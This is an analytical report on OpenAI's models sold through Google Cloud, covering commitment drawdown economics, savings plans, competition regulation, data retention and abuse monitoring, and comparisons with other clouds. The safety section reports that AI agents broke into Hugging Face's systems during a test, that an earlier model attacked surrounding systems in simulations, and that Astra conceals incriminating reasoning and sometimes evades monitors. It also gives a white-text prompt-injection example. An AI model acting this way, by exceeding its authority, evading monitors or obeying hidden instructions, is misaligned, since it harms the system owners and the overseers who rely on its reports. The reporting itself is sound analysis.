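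A company in this position needs something useful to buy. *Why Google Cloud Marketplace Matters for Enterprise Procurement*, a guide by the consultancy Redress Compliance, describes Marketplace purchases as a buffer against a shortfall. For example, if the company was already planning to buy a security product directly from its maker, it can buy it through Marketplace instead and use up some of the $1.5 million.

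### Google's rules for Marketplace purchases

Under Google Cloud's published drawdown rules, all of a customer's Marketplace spending "may count" towards its minimum commitment, apart from a list of exclusions. An eligible $1 million purchase can therefore reduce the outstanding commitment by the full amount.

Google does not count spending on products that run outside Google Cloud toward a commitment. This rule should not exclude OpenAI's models, because Digital Matters reports that they run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure. It would probably exclude Codex's cloud tasks, since they run on OpenAI's machines. Google also excludes professional services, so a company that hires consultants to build an agent with GPT-6 Astra could count its spending on tokens but not the consultants' fees.

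Google must also do the billing for a purchase to count toward a spend commitment. Redress Compliance warns that a software licence bought directly from the developer does not count, even if the customer runs the software on Google's machines. By the same logic, a company with an existing OpenAI contract would have to move its purchases to Marketplace before they could count.

Google's public rules include no cap on how much of a customer's direct purchases can count toward its commitment. For purchases through resellers, the trade publication ChannelE2E reported that since 9 June 2025 Google has counted them in full until they reach 25% of the total commitment, which is $2.5 million on a $10 million commitment. CRN's *Google Cloud Revamps Marketplace To Boost Partner Profitability* reported the same cap.

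A second guide, Redress Compliance's *Google Cloud commit swap and substitution rights*, describes a cap on Marketplace drawdown but doesn't limit it to resellers. It may be referring to individual contracts, which can be stricter than the public rules, so a buyer would need to check its own. Google can also change its list of exclusions at its sole discretion, which is a risk for a customer with years left on a commitment.

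Google's treatment of Claude is the best evidence of how it treats other companies' models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google invoices customers for the version of Claude that Google runs. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* advertises that the version Anthropic runs also "retires Google Cloud commitment", meaning that it counts towards the customer's spend commitment. Google's list of exclusions does not include AI models, and Anthropic mentions no reduced rate for them. Partner models therefore appear to follow the general Marketplace rule.

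### What the companies promised for OpenAI's models

OpenAI and Google both promised that purchases of OpenAI's models would count towards spend commitments, but neither appears to have said what share of a purchase would count or whether a cap would apply. Under the general rule, the share would be 100%.

The promise presumably also covers Codex when a developer connects it to Google, because Codex then uses the same models. Digital Matters found no mention of promotional or nonprofit credits in the announcements, so start-ups that pay their Google bills with such credits may not be able to use them for GPT-6 Astra.

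A purchase can also count towards a commitment without getting the commitment's discount. The CMA found in 2024 that Microsoft's customers could count other companies' products towards their commitments but got no discount on those products. Google does not appear to have said whether a customer's negotiated discount will apply to OpenAI's models.

### What a $1 million purchase really costs

The saving is easiest to see if we assume that Google and OpenAI charge the same price and that the customer has to pay for any shortfall. C is the commitment, S is the customer's other eligible spending, M is its OpenAI purchases, and e is the share of those purchases that counts towards the commitment (1 if everything counts).

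If the company buys directly from OpenAI, it pays Google either C or S, whichever is larger, and pays OpenAI separately. Its total outlay is:

max(C, S) + M

If it buys through Google, the countable part of the purchase joins its other eligible spending, and it pays the rest on top:

max(C, S + eM) + (1 − e)M

The table shows the results for a $10 million commitment and $1 million of OpenAI purchases.

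| How the company buys | Total if other eligible spending is $8.5m | Total if other eligible spending is $10.5m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly from OpenAI | $11m | $11.5m |
| Through Google, a quarter counts | $10.75m | $11.5m |
| Through Google, everything counts | $10m | $11.5m |

With $8.5 million of other spending, the company owes Google $10 million with or without the OpenAI models. If all its spending counts toward the commitment, the models add nothing to its costs, because they use $1 million that it would otherwise have wasted. With $10.5 million of other spending, the company has already met its commitment, so the models cost it another $1 million whoever sells them.

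Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the saving is the smaller of eM and the shortfall, C − S, or zero if there is no shortfall. If the company with $8.5 million of other spending bought $2 million of OpenAI tokens, it would save $1.5 million and pay the remaining $500,000 as usual.

The quarter in the table is hypothetical and works differently from Google's 25% cap on reseller purchases, which limits the total that can count toward the commitment. The company could buy $1 million of tokens through a reseller and count all of it if at least $1 million remained under the cap. If it had already counted $2 million of other software, only $500,000 of the tokens would count, and it would pay $10.5 million in all.

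The company has to decide where to buy before it knows which column will apply. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the expected saving with full drawdown is $500,000.

The assumption of equal prices matters less to a company with a shortfall. If Google charged 10% more than OpenAI, the tokens would cost $1.1 million, but the company in the first column would still pay $10 million overall. The company in the second column would pay $11.6 million, which is $100,000 more than it would pay if it bought the tokens from OpenAI.

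Google's fee might give OpenAI a reason to charge more. Reuters reported that cloud providers usually take a cut of such sales. According to ChannelE2E, Google takes 3% of smaller Marketplace deals, 2% of private offers between $1 million and $10 million, and 1.5% of larger ones. At 2%, the fee on this purchase would be $20,000, which is small compared with a possible saving of $1 million. But those rates are for ordinary software, and neither company has disclosed what OpenAI pays.

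The other assumption, that the company would otherwise lose the unspent $1.5 million, matters more. If Google let the company carry that money into the next year, and the company had a use for it then, there would be little to save. The same is true if the company could spend the money on other software that it already buys elsewhere. In either case, it would be wrong to credit the whole $1 million to the OpenAI deal.

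### Flexible Savings Plans

Google also promised that OpenAI purchases would count towards its Flexible Savings Plans, which give customers lower prices if they commit to spending a set amount on Google's AI products each month. Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026) reported in August that the discount was 10% for a one-year plan and 20% for a three-year plan. Michael Gerstenhaber of Google Cloud told Axios that customers could pay as they went at first and commit to more once they knew how their employees used Gemini.

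Google Cloud's *Flexible Savings Plans* defines the share of a plan that a customer has used as the discounted cost of its usage divided by the commitment. A one-year plan with a monthly commitment of $9,000 therefore appears to cover $10,000 of usage at list prices.

| Usage in the month, at list prices | Cost without the plan | Cost with the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $8,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 |
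| $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| $12,000 | $12,000 | $11,000 |

The customer saves money only if it uses more than 90% of what the plan covers. On a three-year plan, which has a larger discount, the threshold is 80%. Unused money does not carry over to the next month, and Google charges the ordinary price for anything above the limit. The customer cannot cancel or change the plan after buying it.

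A Flexible Savings Plan measures usage over a month, so a company that processes most of its documents in the last week can still use its whole commitment. Under Google's standard spending discounts, which measure usage every hour, a customer whose usage falls below its commitment overnight loses part of what it paid for.

Falling prices are a risk because the customer commits to a dollar amount, not a number of tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. If Google offered the new model at that price, a company that spent $10,000 a month on the old one could switch and use the same number of tokens, and its usage would come to $8,000 at list prices. It would still owe $9,000. It could spend the remainder on Gemini or another eligible product, but only if it had a use for one. A three-year commitment adds 10 percentage points to the discount, but that is a long time to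 bear this risk.

It is also not certain that OpenAI's models will get the discount. Pogorelec wrote that they would qualify for the plans, which offer lower token costs "across model providers", and this suggests that they will. But Google's documentation lists some products, such as provisioned throughput (processing capacity reserved in advance), that use up a plan's commitment without being discounted. Customers would want to see OpenAI's models on Google's list of discounted items before buying a plan for them.

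Drawdown counts a purchase towards a commitment the customer has already made, without changing the price of a token, whereas a savings plan lowers the price in exchange for a new commitment. The existing commitment can cancel out the savings from the plan. In the first column of the earlier example, the company pays $10 million in total whether its OpenAI tokens cost $1 million or, with a 10% discount, $900,000. If payments under the plan count towards the larger commitment, the discount would save this company nothing unless it used the difference to buy more tokens.

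Google announced other ways to control AI costs at about the same time. According to Axios, it planned discounts of up to 50% for tasks that can wait for off-peak periods, which would save far more on overnight work than a savings plan. Google does not appear to have said whether OpenAI's models will be eligible. CFOtech Asia described a tool that flags projects whose spending rises above its normal level. This could help customers with a savings plan, since a runaway agent would quickly exhaust the discounted amount.

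### The case for buying through Google

A company with no shortfall may still prefer to buy this way because it gets one contract and one invoice and, as Fried noted, does not have to establish a separate relationship with OpenAI. Avoiding the approval of a new supplier might be worth more to the company than a modest price difference.

Anthropic's sales suggest that many customers like to buy models from their cloud provider. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms accounted for 47% of its revenue in 2025, according to a securities filing that Reuters reviewed. The share does not show how much of that revenue depended on spend commitments, because some customers will have chosen a cloud platform for its security or because their data was already there.

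The arrangement also removes a disadvantage that OpenAI had with Google's customers. Previously, a company with $1.5 million left to spend on its commitment could use Gemini or Claude at no extra cost, but had to pay OpenAI in full. Even if its engineers preferred GPT-6 Astra, its finance department had a strong argument for one of the others. Once OpenAI's models also count toward the commitment, a company that stays with Google can choose among all three on their merits.

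### Do commitments tie customers to one cloud?

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, studied the cloud market before the CMA did. It flagged committed spend discounts as a warning sign because they encourage customers to rely on a single provider, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*.

The CMA's working paper gives an example of how this could happen. A customer needs 100 units of cloud services at £1 each. It cannot easily move 75 of them from its current provider, perhaps because it built its software around that provider's database, but it could buy the other 25 anywhere. The provider offers 2% off everything if the customer buys at least 95 units from it.

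A rival can win five units by matching the 2% discount, because the customer still buys 95 from its main provider. If the rival won a sixth, the customer would lose its discount on the remaining 94 units, which is worth £1.88. The rival would have to make up for that loss on a sale of only six units, so it would need to cut its price by 33%. If it won all 25 units, it could spread the loss over more sales, but it would still need an 8% discount to match an offer of 2%.

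The rival may decide this is not worthwhile. Suppose each unit costs it 91p to supply. It makes a profit of 35p by selling five units at 98p, but only 25p by selling 25 units at 92p. It would earn more by leaving most of the business to the main provider, and the customer would have less real choice.

The incentive to buy through Google is stronger for a customer that is about to miss its commitment. In the OpenAI example, the company with $8.5 million of other spending gets $1 million of tokens from Google at no extra cost. To match that, OpenAI itself or Amazon, which also sells OpenAI's models, would have to give the tokens away. Once the company has met its commitment, this advantage disappears and sellers can compete on price again.

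The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) nevertheless concludes that these agreements, "in their current form and application", were not harming competition in the cloud market. The CMA found that rival providers could compete against them profitably, though it acknowledged that the agreements are widespread and can influence where customers run their software.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, but it does not cover Google's contracts well. The CMA analysed how much of customers' demand the commitments covered only for Microsoft and Amazon. *The impact of CSAs on competition*, an appendix to the CMA's decision, attributes the omission of other providers to limited data. Google's smaller size makes harm to the whole market less likely. Its share of the UK and European market for basic cloud infrastructure was between 5% and 10% in 2024, while Amazon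 and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40%. Leaving Google can still be expensive for an individual company, even if Google is too small for its contracts to distort the market.

The decision also came out more than a year before the OpenAI announcement. The CMA found that AI played a limited part in customers' choice of cloud at the time, but expected it to become more important. If companies come to spend a large part of their cloud budgets on models, commitments will cover a good deal of spending they could otherwise move quite easily. A program can call a model at another provider without moving a database, so model purchases resemble the 25 units in the CMA's example more than the 75.

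The CMA was more worried about other obstacles to switching. Fewer than 1% of customers switched cloud provider each year, which it blamed on technical differences between clouds and on egress fees, which providers charge customers for moving data out. These obstacles also make it more attractive to buy OpenAI's models wherever the data already is, so a customer with data on Google Cloud might buy them there even without a spend commitment.

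The CMA's inquiry group recommended investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon should have strategic market status in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose rules on their conduct. On 31 March 2026, the CMA's board decided not to open those investigations, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* reported that the board instead accepted non-binding promises from the two companies on egress fees and on making their services work with other clouds. The board planned to review progress after six months, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*.

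The recommended investigations did not target Google. CISPE (2025), a trade association of European cloud providers, criticised Google's exclusion and pointed out that Google is still far larger than any European provider. CISPE's members compete with Google and would gain from tighter rules, but their complaint fits the CMA's example, in which a small provider has less room to offer the large discounts needed to win a customer away from a commitment.

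A company that buys OpenAI's models through Google could become more tied to Google when it renews its commitment. If OpenAI purchases have raised its eligible spending from $8.5 million to $9.5 million, Google has a reason to ask for a larger commitment next time. By agreeing, the company would take on a new obligation because of purchases it made to use up the old one. It could avoid this by using OpenAI purchases to cover the current shortfall, then basing its next commitment only on the services it cannot easily move.

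## Data protection and misuse safeguards

By default, Google keeps everything customers send to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, and all the models' responses, for up to 30 days to check for misuse. Customers can ask for an exemption, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. These rules, which were in Google's documentation by late November 2026, qualify what Google promised in October.

### What Google promised about data

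In October, Google promised that prompts, context and outputs would stay within designated data boundaries and would not be used to train foundation models, Pogorelec reported. Context is the material a program sends with a question, such as a customer's file.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* rules out using customers' data to train or fine-tune any model without their permission, and this covers previews as well as finished products. OpenAI has had the same default for its own API since March 2023, so the promise gives customers little that they would not get from OpenAI directly.

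The promise about boundaries is harder to interpret because customers normally have to accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* before using OpenAI's frontier models. The addendum instructs Google to store prompts and outputs "outside Customer's Account". The data stays with Google, but the customer does not control the stored copy.

Google's documentation is also inconsistent about where the copy is stored. Google Cloud's abuse monitoring page, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, gives the location as the region the customer chose for the project. The page on zero data retention gives it as the United States, and is probably right because it deals specifically with OpenAI's models. If so, a German insurer that keeps its claims in Frankfurt would have copies in the US by default. The addendum leaves Google's existing obligations on data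 location in force, so an insurer with a data location clause in its contract should ask Google which rule applies before sending any claims.

### Access controls and audit logs

OpenAI wrote that the arrangement would pair its models with Google Cloud's access controls and "centralized data governance". That description is accurate for the basic controls but less accurate for the newer ones.

Access controls determine which people and programs can use a model. The insurer could allow only its claims application to call GPT-6.1 Sol. VPC Service Controls, which Digital Matters lists among the protections for OpenAI's models, put a perimeter around the insurer's projects, so someone who steals a valid password can't simply copy the claims to their own Google Cloud project. Audit logs record administrative actions, such as who gave the application its permission.

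None of this checks whether a permitted action is sensible. An employee with access to the model can still give it a claim they had no reason to open, and an agent allowed to send email can send it to the wrong person.

Google's new request log for Gemini and Claude also records the region, response time and any error code, and a customer can label requests by team. It never records the text, so the insurer could see that its claims application sent 40,000 tokens at 3 a.m., but not what was in them. The log doesn't cover OpenAI's models, so with GPT-6.1 Sol the insurer would probably have to build even this basic record into its own application.

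Google's semantic governance policies check an agent's actions before it takes them. When a model calls a tool, for example to approve a payment, a policy engine compares the action with the company's rules and, by default, with the user's request. This helps against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document the agent will read. For example, a claimant might add a line in white text telling the agent to approve the claim.

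On 26 October, Google extended these policies to models from other developers, including those that an agent calls through OpenAI's Chat Completions API, according to Google Cloud's release notes. The extension depends on the format of the request and not on who hosts the model, so it is only weak evidence about the models in the preview. It also has two gaps that matter to their users:

- The engine cannot read streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. Developers who want the protection have to turn streaming off, and users then wait for the whole answer.
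- Google does not list OpenAI's newer Responses API. Codex uses that format on Amazon's cloud, and Google's page on zero data retention mentions Responses requests for OpenAI's models, so the policies may not cover Codex at all.

Customers must also update their authorisation rules to match each developer's request path. A company that switches its agent from Gemini to GPT-6 Astra and forgets to do this could lose the protection without noticing.

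A third tool lets an application attach an anonymous identifier for each end user to its requests, so that Google can act against one person who misuses the model instead of the whole project. It has been available for Gemini since 11 November and matters most to companies that resell access to a model, as Box plans to do. Google's release notes list the tool for Gemini and Google's video model Veo but not for OpenAI's models, so one abusive user could put access to GPT-6 Astra at risk for all of Box's customers.

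### Zero data retention

Zero data retention means the provider does not keep prompts or outputs after processing a request. In October, Google listed it as "coming soon" for OpenAI's models. By late November, Google Cloud was offering it to approved projects.

The insurer would give its Google account team the IDs of the projects that need it. The team passes the request to OpenAI for approval, and Google then changes the settings, which can take 24 hours to reach all its machines. A banner appears on the model's page in Model Garden when the change is active, and the insurer should wait for it before sending medical records.

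A company that OpenAI has approved for zero retention on the OpenAI API needs a separate approval for Google. Setting "store: false" in a Responses request does not turn off Google's 30-day log.

Once zero retention is on, Google processes the text without writing it to disk. It may keep prompts in memory for up to 24 hours to answer repeated requests faster, and it still records token counts and response times. Google's abuse logs would not contain the insurer's claims, so a thief who later broke into the logs could not read them there.

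The insurer no longer has zero retention if it turns on Google's optional log, which saves the insurer's own copy of requests and responses in a database table. Some add-on features also keep data. If an agent uses Google's ordinary search tool, Google stores the queries for up to three days, and the customer cannot turn this off. Approval applies project by project, so if an employee tests the same claims in an unapproved project, a copy is kept for 30 days.

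### Confidential Computing

Zero data retention protects data after a request, and Confidential Computing, which Google also promised for later, protects it while the model processes it.

Cloud providers normally encrypt data on disks and networks, but a processor has to decrypt the data to use it. Someone who controls the machine could, in principle, read it from memory then. Confidential Computing processes the data in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that other software and the machine's operator cannot access.

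A customer can check this through attestation. The hardware signs a statement describing the running environment, and the customer's program verifies the signature before it sends anything. According to Google Cloud, its customer Vertebrae, which processes workplace discussions, said it needed such proof for both the main processor and the graphics chip. Most of a model's computation runs on the graphics chip, so protecting only the main processor would leave much of the data exposed.

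Google acknowledges that securing the hardware that runs the model is not enough. A system that receives and forwards the request could read an unencrypted prompt before it reaches that hardware, so Google has released open-source software for encrypting prompts.

Approved software can still expose data after it passes attestation. If it copies each prompt to an abuse log, the copy is outside the protected environment, so the insurer would also want zero retention. Neither attestation nor zero retention would stop the model from giving a wrong answer or disclosing one claimant's details to another.

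Google does not appear to have released Confidential Computing for OpenAI's models by late November, or to have explained how it would work. Google Cloud has promoted the technology as a way to share proprietary models securely, so it could also help OpenAI keep the weights of GPT-6 Astra from a competitor.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's concern with its customers' requests is that people, or the model itself, might misuse Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. On 1 September, two days before the release, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, which no earlier OpenAI model had done.

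The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

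OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but information about those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

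The expert-led tests are stronger evidence because they did not start from known flaws. Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

The rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, and the V8 results come from a version with fewer restrictions than the one ordinary customers get. OpenAI reserves Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for approved testers and Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Google runs a similar programme for its own models and documents how to enrol in Anthropic's, but it does not appear to have said whether customers can use Daybreak Blue through Google Cloud. A security company that needs these abilities would have to check before moving its account.

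### The safeguards OpenAI attached

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests even when users try to trick it, which is known as jailbreaking. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some attempts still succeed, OpenAI adds classifiers, smaller programs that look for signs of misuse. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

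OpenAI also wanted to stop Astra from attacking systems on its own initiative. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that test to see whether Astra would do the same. In simulations without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

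In OpenAI's own service, another set of classifiers monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and stops the model if it seems to be exceeding its authority. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A company that runs an agent overnight would need a way to detect the interruption and restart the task.

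OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a weakness in this monitoring. Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details in it. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to evade the monitors. OpenAI has seen this mainly in tests that included instructions to evade, and otherwise found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules.

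### Who looks for misuse on Google Cloud

Astra's trained refusals are part of the model, so they should work wherever it runs, but the classifiers are separate programs that someone has to operate. OpenAI says it monitors all of Astra's tool use in its "external deployment", but neither company appears to have said whether this includes requests that Google processes.

In its documentation, Google designates every version of GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna as "Advanced AI", a category with stricter monitoring. Google logs all prompts and responses for these models, and both Google and the models' developers run automated tools on the logs. An August version of Google Cloud's page mentioned only Google's tools and listed only Anthropic's models. OpenAI therefore appears to share the automated monitoring, while Google stores the data and deals with the customer. Google employees may read flagged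 prompts, ask the customer about them and suspend the customer's access.

Google has different rules for its own models. The table compares them, using Google's late-November documentation.

| | Ordinary Google models | Google's frontier models | OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What Google may log | Prompts, after a classifier finds suspicious activity | Prompts and responses | All prompts and responses |
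| Maximum storage | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Where | The customer's chosen region | The customer's own environment | Google's storage, apparently in the US |
| Can Google employees read them? | Yes, if flagged | Only for customers on Google's standard online terms | Yes, if flagged |
| Main exemption | Customers with a negotiated master agreement | None from logging | Projects that OpenAI approves for zero retention |

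A large company with a master agreement may be accustomed to Google not logging its Gemini prompts for abuse monitoring. If it switches to GPT-6 Luna to sort its mail, Google will log everything, even though Luna is a cheap model for simple tasks. This logging doesn't apply to the older gpt-oss models, so a company could avoid it by using one of them, though the quality would be considerably lower.

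Customers cannot encrypt the logs with keys they control, so the insurer can't make the logs unreadable by disabling a key, as it can with much of its other data on Google Cloud. During a preview, Google's terms for pre-release products also govern how Google processes the logs.

Someone with the right permission consents to this monitoring on behalf of the whole company by accepting the addendum, which takes a few clicks and is done once for each project. Administrators can withhold that permission or block the models entirely, which would be wise until the company's lawyers have read the terms.

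Google has not said whether OpenAI's employees can read the logs or whether the data leaves Google's systems. It explicitly requires customers of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to agree to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Google states no such condition for OpenAI, so OpenAI's tools might run inside Google's systems, but this is a guess. Google describes only the analysis of stored logs, so it is unclear whether anything on Google Cloud can stop Astra in the middle of an unauthorised action, as OpenAI's own monitors can.

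### Looking for misuse without keeping data

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that monitoring and zero retention conflict because some misuse becomes visible only across several requests. An attacker might ask one day how a certain program handles memory, then ask for help with a crash, and later for code that runs after the crash. Each request could come from an ordinary programmer, but together they look like preparation for an attack. If the provider deletes each request immediately, it cannot compare them.

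Anthropic initially dealt with this by requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data storage for its strongest models, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. It later announced an alternative for companies that cannot allow such storage.

Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer keeps its prompts and responses in storage it controls, and automated systems search them for suspicious patterns. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem. The customer can look at the underlying text and decide whether to show it to OpenAI, for example to appeal a suspension.

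Google's instructions for zero retention don't mention this system or a similar one. When OpenAI approves a project, Google turns off the 30-day log and the project no longer needs the addendum. Google could still check each request as it arrives, but it hasn't said whether it does. The main safeguard against a patient attacker may therefore be OpenAI's decision about whom to approve.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models from a customer that buys from it directly, with advance written notice. It also reserves the right to have people review flagged content in some cases. It keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings. Google's page lists no equivalent rules for OpenAI's models, so an approved customer does not know what could cause it to lose approval.

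If Google or OpenAI suspected misuse in an approved project, Google would have token counts and timings but no stored text. The insurer would have to show from its own records that its requests were legitimate. It should keep a log of them, encrypt it with its own keys, and set a deletion date that its privacy rules allow.

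## Earlier sales through Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and Google's reasons to follow

Google could not have made its October offer before 27 April 2026, when Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract to end Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's models. Microsoft kept much else, probably including a share of what OpenAI earns through Google.

### What Microsoft kept

Under the new terms (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains a major shareholder in OpenAI.

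Microsoft is also still OpenAI's "primary cloud partner". The only concrete privilege the summary attaches to this title is that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. The summary includes no minimum length for Azure's lead. In September, GPT-6 Astra came out on Azure five days before it came out on Amazon's cloud.

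Before April, Microsoft and OpenAI each paid the other a share of certain revenue. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, but with a total cap. The percentage is 20 and the companies did not specify the cap, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. The old contract would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Axios reported that Brockman told reporters in September that he personally believed OpenAI had done so, but his view does not affect what OpenAI owes Microsoft under the new terms.

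The 20% revenue share probably applies to sales through Google. Microsoft's summary of the contract permits sales on other clouds and lists no exception for them, and Microsoft would likely have mentioned one. But the summary is not the contract, and it does not define the revenue on which OpenAI pays. If a customer paid Google $1 million for tokens and Google passed on $800,000, Microsoft's share could be $200,000 or $160,000.

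The cap also affects how much an extra sale costs OpenAI. If OpenAI will reach the cap before the end of 2030 anyway, a sale through Google makes it pay Microsoft sooner but doesn't change the total. If OpenAI will never reach the cap, it pays Microsoft 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue.

Microsoft has stopped making payments to OpenAI, which may give OpenAI a reason to prefer that companies buy its models from Google or Amazon. Microsoft did not say which sales those payments covered. If they covered Azure's sales of OpenAI's models and nothing has replaced them, OpenAI no longer gets a share when a company buys GPT-6 Astra from Microsoft.

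### Amazon

Amazon announced its offer on 28 April, one day after the contract change. It could move this quickly because it had made a deal with OpenAI in February. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of computing capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

The February deal also made Amazon the only outside cloud provider to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage teams of agents. The announcement with Google does not mention this platform, and the term "frontier models" does not imply that it is included.

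Microsoft was unhappy with the February deal. Quartz (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Microsoft considered suing Amazon and OpenAI for infringing its exclusive rights. Microsoft never sued, and the April contract removed most of the grounds for a dispute.

Amazon began with a limited preview of the models, Codex and Managed Agents. It made GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex generally available on 1 June, 34 days after the announcement. The 1 June date is less certain than the others here because it comes from *AI Coding Assistant Enters the Company Security Network*, an excitedly written blog post that cites another website for it.

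AWS could add a model much faster once the service existed. It announced on 8 September that GPT-6 Astra was generally available, having announced no preview beforehand. Amazon runs the model on Bedrock's own inference engine, and customers could use it from Codex on the first day.

Google's announcement came almost six months after Amazon's, and neither Google nor OpenAI has explained the gap. Google may have had less reason to hurry because it had no comparable investment in OpenAI and owns a stake in Anthropic.

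### Oracle

OpenAI announced the Oracle arrangement on 10 June. Many Oracle customers commit to buying Universal Credits, which they can spend on a range of Oracle's cloud services. OpenAI said these customers would be able to spend eligible credits on its models and Codex "in the coming weeks". In an FAQ, Oracle gave GPT-5.5 as an example of the models and warned that eligibility might vary.

Buying through Oracle is slower than picking a model from a catalogue. The customer fills in a form on Oracle's sign-up page and waits for a call from a sales representative. The representative helps arrange a private offer, meaning a price and terms for that customer. Only customers in the United States can apply. Oracle has since added ChatGPT Work to the offer.

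Oracle's page says that customers can build with "the OpenAI API", which suggests that OpenAI runs the models and Oracle only sells access to them. If so, a hospital that keeps patient records on Oracle's cloud could pay for GPT-6 Astra from its existing Oracle budget, but it would still have to send the records to OpenAI. Its security staff would also have to review OpenAI, just as they would for a direct purchase. A hospital with its records on Amazon's cloud could have Amazon process them instead.

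Oracle and OpenAI do not appear to have published the date on which the offer opened.

### Microsoft and GPT-6 Astra

Microsoft sold OpenAI's models long before the contract change, so its introduction of Astra is the best comparison. Microsoft announced the model on its Azure blog on 3 September, the day OpenAI released it. At first only customers in a Limited Access Program could use it, through Microsoft Foundry, Azure's counterpart to Model Garden.

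OpenAI also limited its own release to selected organisations at first, and promised paying ChatGPT users and API developers access within days, so Microsoft's customers were not at a particular disadvantage.

The restriction on Azure was apparently short. Microsoft now describes Astra as "generally available" in the web address of the same Azure post, which it last changed on the evening of 4 September. The post's summary still mentions the limited programme, so it is uncertain exactly when the restriction ended.

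### The four clouds compared

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Oracle | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | GPT-6 Astra from 3 September, besides earlier models | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 from 1 June, GPT-6 Astra from 8 September | OpenAI's frontier models, with GPT-5.5 as the example in June | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Codex | Can send its requests to Azure | Can send its requests to Bedrock | Part of the offer | Can send its requests to Google Cloud, in the private preview |
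| Who runs the model | Microsoft | Amazon | Apparently OpenAI | Google's infrastructure, day-to-day operator undisclosed |
| Existing commitments | Presumably count, as for other Azure services | Count | Eligible Universal Credits count | Count, share undisclosed |
| Announcement | 3 September (Astra) | 28 April (first offer) | 10 June | 21 October |
| Time to general availability | About a day (Astra) | 34 days (first offer), none for Astra | "In the coming weeks", date undisclosed | "In the coming weeks" |

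Amazon's 34 days are a better guide for Google than Microsoft's one day, because Google was opening a new service, as Amazon was in April. When Astra came out, Microsoft and Amazon only had to add a model to a service that already worked, with prices, contracts and support in place.

For a customer that wants to keep its data with one provider, Google's offer is similar to Amazon's and quite different from Oracle's. The Google offer's main disadvantage in October was that most customers could not use it yet. It also covered fewer OpenAI products than Amazon's.

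### Why Google sells a competitor's models

Google was already earning money by renting machines to OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI said it was using Google Cloud to help run ChatGPT and its API, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型将登陆谷歌云，覆盖三大云服务商* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Under the October agreement, Google also sells OpenAI's models.

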